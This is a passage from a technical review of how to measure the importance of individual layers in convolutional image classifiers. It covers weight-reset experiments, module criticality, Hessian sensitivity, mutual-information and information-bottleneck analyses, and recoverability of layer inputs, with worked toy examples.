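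The upper layers became more robust as Zhang and colleagues made the network wider. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task with the same number of classes. They interpret this to mean that a large network on an easy task relies on the training of only a few layers. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues used the same test to compare tasks, with networks of similar size that control a robot arm from camera images. They concluded that networks needed to learn more when the colours and textures of the simulated scene kept changing.

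In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the lower layers were critical and the upper ones ambient, though more layers were critical than in the MNIST network. ResNets had critical layers throughout the network. The sensitive layers were near the beginning of each stage, as in a small VGG. This agrees with the block deletion results, where the downsampling blocks at the stage boundaries mattered most.

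Residual blocks that tolerated a reset to their initial weights also tolerated new random weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signal from the skip connection outweighs the signal from the branch in these blocks. They also built a ResNet with four stages of four blocks and, for each prediction, replaced one block in every stage with a randomly weighted version. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.08% to 88.24%. The final classifier of a ResNet, however, tolerated its own initial weights but not new random ones.

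Whether a block is critical also depends on the task. Many blocks that were ambient on CIFAR-10 became sensitive when Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on ImageNet, particularly in smaller networks such as ResNet-18.

Most of these networks had neither batch normalization nor weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. Zhang and colleagues left both out to minimize outside influences on the weights, but this made the networks less accurate. ResNet-50 had an error of about 35% on ImageNet, compared with 25.0% when trained with both. The pattern of critical and ambient layers remained clear in networks trained with both, but for many layers, rewinding to the end of the first epoch did more damage than rewinding to the initial weights. This may be because some layers were further from their initial weights after one epoch than at the end of training, as happened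 in the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the connection was unclear.

### How far the weights moved

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relation between how much training changed a layer's weights and how critical the layer was. They measured the change in two ways, as the root-mean-square change over all the layer's weights and as the largest change in any single weight. In the MNIST network, neither measure was obviously related to the damage from a reset. In VGG-16, some weights in the ambient upper layers had changed a great deal, but the root-mean-square change was smaller in these layers than in the critical ones. ResNet-50 showed a weak relation when trained without batch normalization and weight decay, and no clear relation when trained with them.

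The distance between a layer's learned and reset weights is a poor guide to the layer's contribution because it doesn't account for the direction of the change. A small change that later layers amplify can affect the predictions more than a large change to which they are insensitive.

### Resetting, freezing and removing several layers

Re-initializing a single ambient layer has little effect, but re-initializing several together often does not work, so the number of ambient layers overstates how much training a network can lose. In an MNIST network with five layers of 256 units, Zhang and colleagues could re-initialize any one layer above the first with little effect, but not all of them at once. Re-initializing every other layer worked much better, so about half of the layers could be re-initialized together. Deep ResNets behaved similarly.

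The ImageNet errors given earlier for resetting, freezing and removing residual blocks come from a larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which left the first block of each stage alone. The table gives test errors in percent, with standard deviations after the ±.

| Network and dataset | Fully trained | One block reset, average | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
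| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The three networks differ only in the number of blocks removed, so the error after removal is the same at every depth. On CIFAR-10, training without these blocks raised the error by less than one percentage point, so the task hardly required them. On ImageNet, training without them raised the error by 6.8 to 9.8 points, although resetting a single block raised it by only 0.7 to 3.8 points on average. The blocks clearly mattered as a group, which is not apparent from resetting them one at a time.

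The averages also hide differences between blocks. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a reset raised the error by 3.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.36 points, which suggests that a few blocks accounted for most of the increase.

### Module criticality

Resetting a layer tests only two settings of its weights, with nothing in between. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) examine the weights along the straight line from their trained values back to their initial ones. They define a module as a single convolution or fully connected layer, so their results are more detailed than those for whole residual blocks. In ResNet-18, they could return most modules to their initial weights without much harm, but the second convolution in one block of stage 2 was critical. The pattern was similar with a different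 initialization method and a different training algorithm.

Let w₀ be a module's initial weights and w its trained ones. A point on the line between them is w₀ + α(w − w₀), where α = 1 gives the trained weights and α = 0 the initial ones. As Chatterji and colleagues reduced α, the error rose steadily, sooner for critical modules than for others. They also added random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights, to test whether the network tolerated small departures from the line. The criticality of a module is

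μ = min α²‖w − w₀‖² / σ²

where ‖w − w₀‖² is the sum of the squared weight changes. The minimum is over all values of α and σ between 0 and 1 for which the average training error with noise stays at or below a chosen limit. A module has low criticality if its weights can return most of the way to the start and tolerate a lot of noise there. If they can return all the way, α is 0 and so is the criticality.

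Suppose we ignore the noise and require the toy network's output to stay at 3.5 or above. Resetting block 2 to its initial weight gives an output of 3.7, so its criticality is 0. Block 1's weight can fall only from 2 to 1.75, which is 1.25 above its initial value, so α = 1.25/1.5 ≈ 0.83 and the numerator is 1.25² ≈ 1.56.

Chatterji and colleagues developed the measure to explain generalization, which is how well a network's performance on its training images carries over to new ones. If most layers can return nearly to their random starting weights, the training data determined less of the network, and the network had less capacity to memorize. They make this precise with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits the error on new data based on how far the weights have moved from values chosen before training. The bound applies to a network with noise in its weights, so to extend it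 to the original network, they assume that moving weights toward their initial values and adding noise does not reduce the test error.

They tested whether total criticality, summed over modules, predicts the gap between test and training error across nine networks. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair, was 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The highest τ for any other measure was 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100.

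A τ of 0.55 means that criticality ordered 28 of the 36 pairs of networks correctly. But 14 of the 36 pairs compare a convolutional network with a fully connected one, and these are easy to order because fully connected networks generalize much worse. Among the seven convolutional networks, criticality ordered 14 of 21 pairs correctly on each dataset, compared with about half for guessing. The largest error was for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, which had the lowest criticality of all nine networks but the widest generalization gap of the seven convolutional ones.

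Criticality also depends on a network's initial weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning* (2020) extends the measure to networks that start from weights trained on another task, and reports that the higher layers tolerate less displacement. In VGG networks trained from random weights, the lower layers were the critical ones. The lower layers of a pretrained network can already detect edges and textures, so they may have little left to learn, which would explain the difference. Resetting a layer to its pretrained weights measures only what the layer learned from the new task.

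### Measures based on gradients

Resets need a finished network, but some measures use the gradients that training computes anyway. Cruciata, Cruciata and colleagues (2026), in *Learn&Drop*, calculate a score for each layer after every epoch in order to save training time. If gᵢⱼ is the gradient for weight i at training step j, the score is

P = 1 − Σᵢ|Σⱼ gᵢⱼ| / ΣᵢΣⱼ|gᵢⱼ|

If a weight's gradients over three steps are 2, 2 and 2, then P = 1 − 6/6 = 0, so training is still pushing the weight in one direction. If the gradients are 3, −2 and −1, they cancel out and P = 1 − 0/6 = 1.

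Once the first few layers have high scores compared with the rest, the method stops training them, stores their outputs and continues with the remaining layers alone. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, this cut training time by 64%, and accuracy fell from 93.12% to 92.84%. For ResNet-152 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training time fell by 67% and accuracy from 82.65% to 79.45%.

This score measures whether a layer is still learning, although Cruciata and colleagues call it layer importance. The finished network uses all the layers, including those that stopped training early. A first convolution that learned to detect edges in a few epochs would have a high P, but resetting it could still ruin the predictions. The score also depends on the training setup. In VGG-11, adding batch normalization reversed the order of the layers' scores. Cruciata and colleagues recommend using batch normalization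 because their method needs the early layers to finish training first.

### Sensitivity to small changes

*Layers Matter* (Moser, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) studies continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. To limit forgetting, Moser and colleagues need to know which layers can change without harm. A small change Δ to one layer's weights raises the loss, the error measure used in training, by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Here H is the layer's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights. The increase is at most about ½s‖Δ‖², where s is the largest eigenvalue of H. Moser and colleagues call s the layer's sensitivity.

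In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the sensitivity was 39 for the first convolution, 3,167 for the first residual stage, 519, 139 and 58 for the next three stages, and 24 for the final classifier. In a ResNet-50 with random weights, it rose at every step, from about 301 in the first convolution to about 127,000 in the classifier. Training therefore reversed the layers' order of sensitivity, except for the first convolution. The architecture alone does not explain the high sensitivity of early layers.

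Moser and colleagues also tracked sensitivity during training. In a ResNet-50 that learned a series of CIFAR-100 tasks from scratch, the classifier was initially more sensitive than the last residual stage (32,600 against 11,500). After the first task it was less sensitive (1.9 against 21.2) and remained so, which means a ranking from the start of training would have been wrong for the finished network.

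Sensitivity and resets can rank the same layers differently. In the toy network, suppose the loss is half the squared difference between the output and 4. Near the trained weights, a small increase in block 1's weight raises the output by twice that amount, and a small increase in block 2's weight raises it by three times that amount. Squaring these factors gives a sensitivity of 4 for block 1 and 9 for block 2. Yet re-initializing block 1 lowers the output by 2.5, and re-initializing block 2 lowers it by only 0.3, because training moved block 1's weight by 1.5 and block 2's by 0.1.

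A common shortcut is to estimate the importance of each weight separately and average the results over the layer. This misses the effect of changing weights together. Suppose two layers have two weights each, and these Hessians:

| Layer | Hessian | Average of the diagonal | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The averages are equal, but changing both weights of layer B in the same direction does twice as much damage as any change of the same size in layer A. In a layer with d weights, the largest eigenvalue can be up to d times the average.

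Moser and colleagues used a classifier with 100 outputs instead of the original 1,000, so the last layer's sensitivity does not describe the classifier trained on ImageNet. Treating each layer separately also leaves out interactions between layers. For the weight changes when ResNet-50 learned a new task, the separate layer terms added up to only about half of the full second-order estimate.

Moser and colleagues also tried protecting each layer in proportion to its measured sensitivity. ResNet-50 then averaged 33.0% accuracy over the CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 45.3% when all layers had equal protection. They think the large sensitivity ratios protected the first stage too strongly and unbalanced the protection of the other layers. Using the square roots of the ratios raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 55.7% to 59.0%, but ResNet-50 still did best with equal protection. The measured values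 are therefore somewhat useful for choosing which layers to protect, but not reliable for setting exactly how strongly to protect them.

### When random weights still pass information on

A layer with random weights still computes something, and its output can preserve much of its input, so a harmless reset does not prove that the layer does nothing. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained and random weights in the same layers of nine ImageNet networks by trying to reconstruct each layer's input from its output. The difference between trained and random weights varied across the networks. We therefore cannot assume that a reset blocks the information passing through a layer, or that training always makes a layer preserve more of it.

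In the upper layers of the MNIST network, re-initialization did little harm, while re-randomization reduced accuracy to chance. Lost information probably does not explain the difference, because both methods give a layer weights from the same distribution, which should preserve about the same amount of information on average. The later layers had learned to use the specific combinations that the original random weights produced. If new weights swapped two of a layer's output channels, no information would be lost, but the next layer would apply the wrong weights to each.

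A bad result after re-randomization is hard to interpret because the layer may have learned something important, or later layers may only have adapted to its particular random weights. Re-initialization reduces the second problem by restoring the layer's initial weights, which the other layers trained alongside. If this reset does no harm, the layer may be idle, or its initial random weights may already do useful work. Removing the same layer helps to distinguish these cases. In the toy network, resetting block 2 lowers the output by 0.3 and skipping it lowers the output by 1, so the block does useful work, and its initial weight could already do most of it.

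## How much of the input each layer keeps

Researchers can measure how much of a layer's input is kept in its output, rather than removing or resetting the layer. In this section, a layer's relevance is the amount of information it keeps about either the original image or the previous layer's output.

### Bits of information about the image

The entropy of a variable X is a measure, in bits, of how uncertain its value is:

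H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely images have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The mutual information between the image X and a layer's output T is the part of this uncertainty that T removes:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about the image that remains once T is known.

Suppose the toy network receives the inputs 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 equally often.

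| Input x | After block 1 | Branch of block 2 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| **Mutual information with x** | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |

Block 2's branch outputs 0 for each of the two smallest inputs, so half of the time one bit of uncertainty about the input remains, an average of 0.5 bits.

By the data processing inequality, if a layer's output T₂ depends only on the previous layer's output T₁, then I(X; T₂) ≤ I(X; T₁). Mutual information with the image therefore cannot increase from layer to layer in a sequential network. Without the skip connection in block 2, all later layers would receive 0 for both of the smallest inputs, so their outputs for those two inputs would be identical. The skip connection carries the values 0 and 1.5 around the branch, and adding them to the branch output preserves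 all 2 bits. The inequality still holds for the whole block because y₂ depends only on y₁.

Losing information can be harmless. If the task is to decide whether x is at least 1, the label has 1 bit of entropy, and block 2's branch still provides all of it. The lost half bit only distinguished two inputs with the same label.

### Why the measured value depends on the method

Mutual information is much less useful when inputs and outputs vary continuously. Specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits, and a network without noise can pass on an unlimited number of them. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) explains that the mutual information between image and layer is therefore infinite for many common networks. Limiting X to a dataset of N images makes the mutual information finite, but most networks give each image a different output,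 so it equals log₂ N at every layer (15.6 bits for 50,000 images).

Researchers reduce the precision of the outputs to get values that differ between layers. One method, binning, divides each unit's output range into intervals and records only which interval each output falls in. The table shows the estimates for the toy network, with bins starting at 0. The true value is 2 bits in every row.

| Values measured | Bins of width 1 | Bins of width 2 | Bins of width 8 |
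|---|---|---|---|
| Input: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| After block 1: 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| After block 2: 0, 1.5, 4, 7 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |

With bins of width 2, the estimated mutual information rises from 0 bits at the input to 1.5 bits after block 1, but only because block 1 spreads the values across more bins. The data processing inequality implies that true mutual information can't increase from one layer to the next.

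Geiger describes a similar violation in a trained network whose hidden layers had 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units. The estimate for the third layer stayed below the estimate for the fourth throughout training, because two units have far fewer combinations of bins than twelve. Convolutional layers, by contrast, have so many units that nearly every image gets its own combination, even with only two bins per unit, so every layer's estimate is again close to log₂ N.

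Another method adds random noise to the outputs before measuring them. The size of the noise has much the same effect as the bin width, because values count as different only if they are far apart relative to the noise.

A network's accuracy can show that an estimate of a layer's information about the label is wrong. Fano's inequality sets the minimum information a layer must carry about the label for the network to reach a given accuracy. For ten equally likely classes and 95% accuracy, the minimum is about 2.9 bits. Geiger cites a study of three networks with accuracies above 95% in which the estimates for the final layers levelled off at about 1, 2 and 3 bits. At least the first two estimates must be wrong, because they are below the minimum.

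### The information bottleneck dispute

Mutual information became a popular way to study layers because of the information bottleneck theory, which Naftali Tishby and others applied to neural networks. In this theory, the best layer keeps whatever helps to predict the label Y and discards everything else about the image X. Its output T minimizes I(X; T) − βI(T; Y), where β sets the weight given to keeping information about the label relative to discarding information about the image.

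In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked both quantities while training small fully connected networks with up to seven hidden layers and 12 binary inputs (4,096 possible patterns). The units used tanh activations, which limit outputs to between −1 and 1, and the estimates used 30 bins per unit. The layers first gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely why the networks did not overfit.

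In a 2018 paper that Geiger reviews, Saxe and colleagues challenged the idea that compression causes good generalization. They found compression in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks. As training makes the weights larger, tanh outputs pile up near −1 and 1 and occupy fewer bins, which lowers the estimate of how much information a layer keeps about the input. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and tend to spread over more bins. Saxe and colleagues also found compression in a badly overfitted tanh network and none in a linear network that generalized well.

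Other researchers did find compression in some ReLU networks. One group adjusted the bins to the range of each layer's outputs and found compression for some random starting weights, but not on average. Compression appeared more reliably with weight decay.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided infinite values by adding noise to the network itself. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier work, in which the noise or bins were only part of the measurement. When every unit is noisy, mutual information is finite and describes the network being studied. Goldfeld and colleagues found that it fell when the outputs for images of the same class moved closer together, and that binning had been measuring this clustering. In a network without noise, outputs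 can cluster while remaining distinct, so clustering does not necessarily lose information.

These early experiments used small networks. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The method compares a layer's outputs for every pair of images in a batch of N and puts the similarities in an N×N matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1. The entropy is approximately −Σᵢ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ. It ranges from 0, when all the outputs are identical and one eigenvalue is 1, to log₂ N, when no two outputs are at all similar and every eigenvalue is 1/N. For the paper's batches of 100 images, the maximum is 6.6 bits.

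Several layers of VGG-16 went through both fitting and compression on the training images, but only the output layer showed compression on the test images. Wickstrøm and colleagues also found in a small network that early stopping, a common way to prevent overfitting, often ended training before compression began. They suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting, the reverse of the original claim. But their estimates depend on how close two outputs must be to count as similar, and they chose this distance to make the similarities match the class labels as well as possible, so the method is designed to pick up the grouping of images by class.

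Geiger concludes in a review that most of the reported compression is geometric, meaning that outputs shrink or cluster, and that the evidence for a causal link between compression and generalization is weaker than the evidence against one. Convolutional layers appeared to lose almost no information about the input at any point in training, at least on the images tested. Networks designed to be fully invertible can also classify images well. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites work by Lorenzen and colleagues that found consistent compression only in the output layer. Mutual information with the image is therefore a poor way to rank the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, because the true values are equal or infinite and the estimates depend on the method used.

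### How far the pixels can vary

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, start from a single image instead of a dataset. They measure how much its pixels can vary while a layer's output stays nearly the same. If a pixel can vary a lot, the layer has discarded most of the information in it. The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the layer's output f.
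2. Add the same tiny amount of random noise to every pixel and measure how strongly the output reacts. The result, δ², is the average squared change in f divided by the variance of the noise.
3. Give each pixel i its own noise level σᵢ. Use gradient descent to make these levels as large as possible while the average squared change in f stays near βδ², where β is a small constant, 0.00015 in their experiments.
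4. Add up the entropies of the noise, log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe), over all the pixels. A higher total means that the layer discards more.

Dividing by δ² in the third step is meant to make layers comparable. Ma and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 trained to recognize bird species. They divided the weights of one layer by 4 and multiplied those of the next by 4, so that the changes cancelled out. This altered the scores of several gradient-based methods, but not the information discarding scores.

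We can work out the result by hand for a layer that reads two pixels. In the last column, we compare each total with the first row's total, using natural logarithms.

| Layer output | σ₁²/β | σ₂²/β | Information discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4x₁ + 4x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x₁ + x₂ | 0.56 | 5 | +0.51 |
| x₁ and x₂ as separate values | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and ½x₂ as separate values | 0.63 | 2.5 | +0.22 |

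Multiplying the whole output by 4 doesn't change the score, as intended. Giving the second pixel a smaller weight raises the score, because that pixel can vary more. But adding the two pixels gives the same score as keeping them separate, even though both pixels can be recovered only from the separate values. Halving one of two separate values also raises the score, even though doubling it would restore it exactly.

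For noise this small, most layers respond almost linearly, so the score mainly reflects how unevenly a layer responds to different pixels. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that halving the weights of half the filters would change the score without discarding any input information, and that the measure fails on invertible networks for the same reason. They define a pixel as discarded when it has little numerical effect on the layer's output. Scores therefore remain comparable across layers if a whole layer is rescaled, but not if its channels are rescaled by different amounts.

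A second measure, reconstruction uncertainty, captures some of what information discarding misses. Ma and colleagues train a decoder to rebuild the image from the layer's output, then measure how much the rebuilt pixels vary under the same kind of noise. If a layer's output does not depend on one pixel of a white wall, information discarding is infinite for that pixel, but the decoder can fill it in from its neighbours. If the layer outputs only the sum of all the pixels, every pixel affects the output, but the decoder cannot recover any of them.

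Both measures were usually higher for deeper networks. In a ResNet, information discarding rose steadily from block to block, and in the bird classifiers the final fully connected layers discarded information especially quickly. When Ma and colleagues replaced a late convolution in VGG-16 and VGG-19 with one that had only four filters, discarding rose sharply at that layer, so the measure can detect a severe bottleneck. However, each score is measured from the image to the layer, so it includes the effects of every earlier layer.

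### Information that a decoder can use

Mutual information includes everything an ideal observer could extract from a layer, however difficult that is. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains the same information as the original text, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it.

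They therefore define usable information, or V-information, relative to a set V of allowed predictors. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p(y) that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, where p(y) is the probability it gives to the correct value. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average value when the predictor can see X. Then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this measure is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed level of Gaussian error, it is proportional to R², the share of Y's variance that linear regression explains.

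Computation can increase usable information. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the task is to predict |x|. The best straight line through these points is flat, so a linear predictor does no better with x than without it. A ReLU layer with two units that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x) makes |x| linearly predictable, because the two outputs sum to |x|. Mutual information with |x| is 0.92 bits both before and after the layer, while linearly usable information rises from zero to its maximum. This can explain why the linear classifiers of Alain and Bengio did better on deeper layers.

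*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information also depends on direction, since the information usable for predicting Y from a layer generally differs from that usable for predicting the layer from Y. A study must therefore state which variable it predicts and which predictors it allows. But usable information is easier to estimate. For simple sets of predictors, Xu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the estimation error that shrink as the number of samples grows.

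### Rebuilding a layer's input from its output

Spiridonov and colleagues apply this idea to single convolutional layers. They measure recoverability, the fraction of the variance of a layer's input that a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. The decoder has to undo only one layer, so the score does not include losses in earlier layers.

Working with patches makes it practical to measure how much of its input a layer keeps. A 3×3 convolution with 128 input channels and 128 output channels turns each patch of 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 input values into 128 output values, a nominal compression factor of 9. A linear decoder for one patch needs about 147,000 weights, while a decoder for full 28×28 input and output maps would need about 10 billion.

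For each layer, Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images to fit the decoder and one from each of 8,000 others to test it. They computed the layer's output for each patch, including any normalization and activation, and found the best linear decoder by least squares. Recoverability is

R² = 1 − MSE(X, X̂)/Var(X)

where X is the input patch, X̂ is its reconstruction and MSE is the mean squared error. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and guessing the average patch every time gives 0. Using several patches per image instead of one changed the scores by at most about 0.01.

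The branch of block 2 in the toy network shows how the decoder affects the result. The branch receives 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 and outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2.5. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.86, while the best possible decoder, which maps 0 to 0.75, has an R² of 0.90. Measured in bits, the branch keeps 75% of the information in its input.

Spiridonov and colleagues also tried decoders that add a small neural network to the linear one, with a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the convolution's output. Wider decoders kept improving the scores of many layers that compress their input, so the linear scores for such layers are lower limits. The results failed two quality checks that the researchers had set in advance, which tested whether wider decoders had stopped improving and whether they were fitting noise. Comparisons between trained and random weights were more stable. In 18 of 20 cases,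 the linear and widest decoders gave the same result for which weights preserved more of the input.

### What nine networks keep

The main experiment covered nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them (VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, AlexNet and DenseNet-121), recoverability started near 1.0 and had dropped to 0.1–0.4 by the final layer, counting only layers with kernels larger than 1×1. In MobileNetV2, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

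This decline depends heavily on the type of layer. Each block of ResNet-50 has a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution, and a 1×1 convolution that increases it again. The convolutions that increase the number of channels had a recoverability of about 1.0 at every depth, while those that reduce it started at 0.84 and declined.

Nominal compression explains part of the difference between types, but it doesn't account for how input values often vary together. If all 1,152 values in a patch rose and fell in step, a single number would describe them. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore count how many principal components, the independent directions in which the patches vary most, are needed to capture 98% of the variance. They divide this count by the number of output channels to get the effective compression. The 3×3 convolutions in the second stage of ResNet-50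 all have the same nominal compression but very different recoverability.

| Block in stage 2 | Nominal compression | Components for 98% of variance | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | about 880 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 9 | about 450 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 9 | about 870 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 9 | about 970 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Spearman's rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 in GoogLeNet to −0.91, excluding AlexNet, which has too few layers. Depth predicted recoverability even better in VGG-16 (−0.97), but poorly in ResNet-50 (−0.28) and MobileNetV2 (−0.18), where different types of layer alternate.

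Some of this correlation is mathematically inevitable. A linear decoder that receives 128 numbers cannot explain more of the variance in the patches than their 128 largest principal components do. The variety of a layer's input and the number of its filters therefore limit how much of that input can be recovered, whatever the filters have learned.

Comparing trained weights with random ones separates the effect of training from this limit. Averaged over layers, trained weights preserved less of the input than random weights in 10 of 13 networks (the nine above, plus VGG-16 and ResNet-18, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The differences (trained minus random) were mostly small. They ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the difference in ResNet-50 was −0.003.

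A small average can result from opposing effects. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time into random weights. Copying the directions in which the trained layer reads its input (its singular vectors) raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying how strongly the layer amplifies different directions lowered recoverability in all 13, as did copying how often each unit is active. In ResNet-50, the three changes were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, respectively. The experiment does not show how the properties interact, so these changes need not add up to the full effect of training.

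Recoverability also depends on the task. The last convolution of VGG-16 had a recoverability of 0.98 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 when it was trained on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. For ResNet-18, the figures were 0.93 and 0.49. When the same layers were given random weights, the average gap between the two tasks across the network was almost the same. The gap therefore seems to come from the inputs that earlier layers supply, not from what each layer does with them.

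### What recoverability leaves out

Recoverability gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. Suppose a patch varies along two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1. A layer can keep only one of them, and adds noise equal to 1% of that direction's variance. Keeping either direction preserves 3.3 bits, but recoverability is about 0.98 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

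The same disagreement appears with realistic filters. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the patches of four ResNet-18 layers as Gaussian variables, which let them calculate mutual information exactly. In one layer, the trained filters preserved 206 bits and random filters 261. In two of the others, the trained filters preserved fewer bits than random filters but had higher recoverability when noise was low. The two measures ranked trained and random filters differently in 6 of 16 comparisons. A layer could lose a small, faint detail that distinguishes two bird species and still have a recoverability close to 1.

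The patch method also underestimates how much a whole layer preserves. A 3×3 convolution with 128 channels in and out, a stride of 1 and padding produces as many values as it receives. The ninefold compression applies only to a single output position, and neighbouring outputs are computed from overlapping patches. A decoder given those neighbouring outputs too would do at least as well and probably much better. This may be why convolutional layers look almost invertible in studies of whole feature maps but lose most of the variance in this study.

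Skip connections are another reason a low score may not mean that the network has lost information. Spiridonov and colleagues measured the convolutions inside the branches of ResNets. Even if the first convolution in a branch discards information, the skip connection can still carry it to the next block.

### Measures based on noise and on single units

How much of the input can be recovered from a layer's output depends on the images the network receives. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) remove this dependence by feeding a layer random noise in which every combination of input values is equally likely. The layer's effective information is the mutual information between this noise and the layer's output.

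Mattsson and colleagues express a layer's effective information as its sensitivity minus its degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the information that each connection would transmit on its own. Degeneracy is the amount lost because connections overlap, as when a unit adds two inputs, making it impossible to tell from the output which one changed. When they added redundant layers to a small network, training barely changed either quantity in those layers, which suggests that the measure can identify layers with little to learn.

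The largest network in the main experiments had 25 inputs, two hidden layers of six units and five outputs, and each measurement used 10 million noise samples. A convolution that reads 1,152 values at a time would need far more samples. Uniform noise also includes input combinations that the trained network may never produce, so a high score can reflect capacity that the network does not use.

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, look for the units that pass information about the label on to the prediction. For a set of units in a layer, relay information is the information shared by the label, the prediction and that set, given the values of the layer's other units. To find the best set without testing every combination, they start with all the units and repeatedly drop the one whose removal loses the least information. For a layer of 20 units,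 this took 30 seconds instead of 24 hours.

Hintze and Adami tested the method on single-hidden-layer networks that recognize handwritten digits, but not on convolutional layers. In a network assembled from ten separate two-unit detectors, one for each digit, the method found the correct pairs. In an ordinary network, the information was spread over many units. When they switched off sets of units, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the assembled network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. Many units that relayed information were not essential, because other units carried the same information. Ablation has the same redundancy problem, and the relay-information method itself can fail when several sets of units are interchangeable.

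### Does keeping more mean mattering more?

An image classifier has to discard most of the information in its input. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits, and a photograph contains far more. A layer that removes differences in lighting or background may help the later layers classify the image, but it would score lower on how much of the input it keeps than a layer that copied its input.

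The comparison with random weights also suggests that preserving the input isn't what makes a layer useful. Random weights preserved more of the input than trained ones in most of the networks that Spiridonov and colleagues tested, yet the resetting experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that new random weights can ruin a network's predictions.

High recoverability can also occur in layers whose training hardly matters. The last convolution of VGG-16 preserved 98% of the variance of its input on CIFAR-10, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the upper layers of VGG networks trained on the same images could be reset to their initial weights with little harm. The two studies used separately trained networks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Spiridonov and colleagues did not remove or reset layers to see whether recoverability predicts the resulting damage.

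If a layer of a sequential network gives the same output for a wolf and a husky, no later layer can tell them apart. A low R² does not prove that a layer has lost the information needed to distinguish classes, because the unexplained variance may be unrelated to the class. Testing for this loss requires a decoder that predicts the class instead of the layer's input.

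## How readable the class is at each layer

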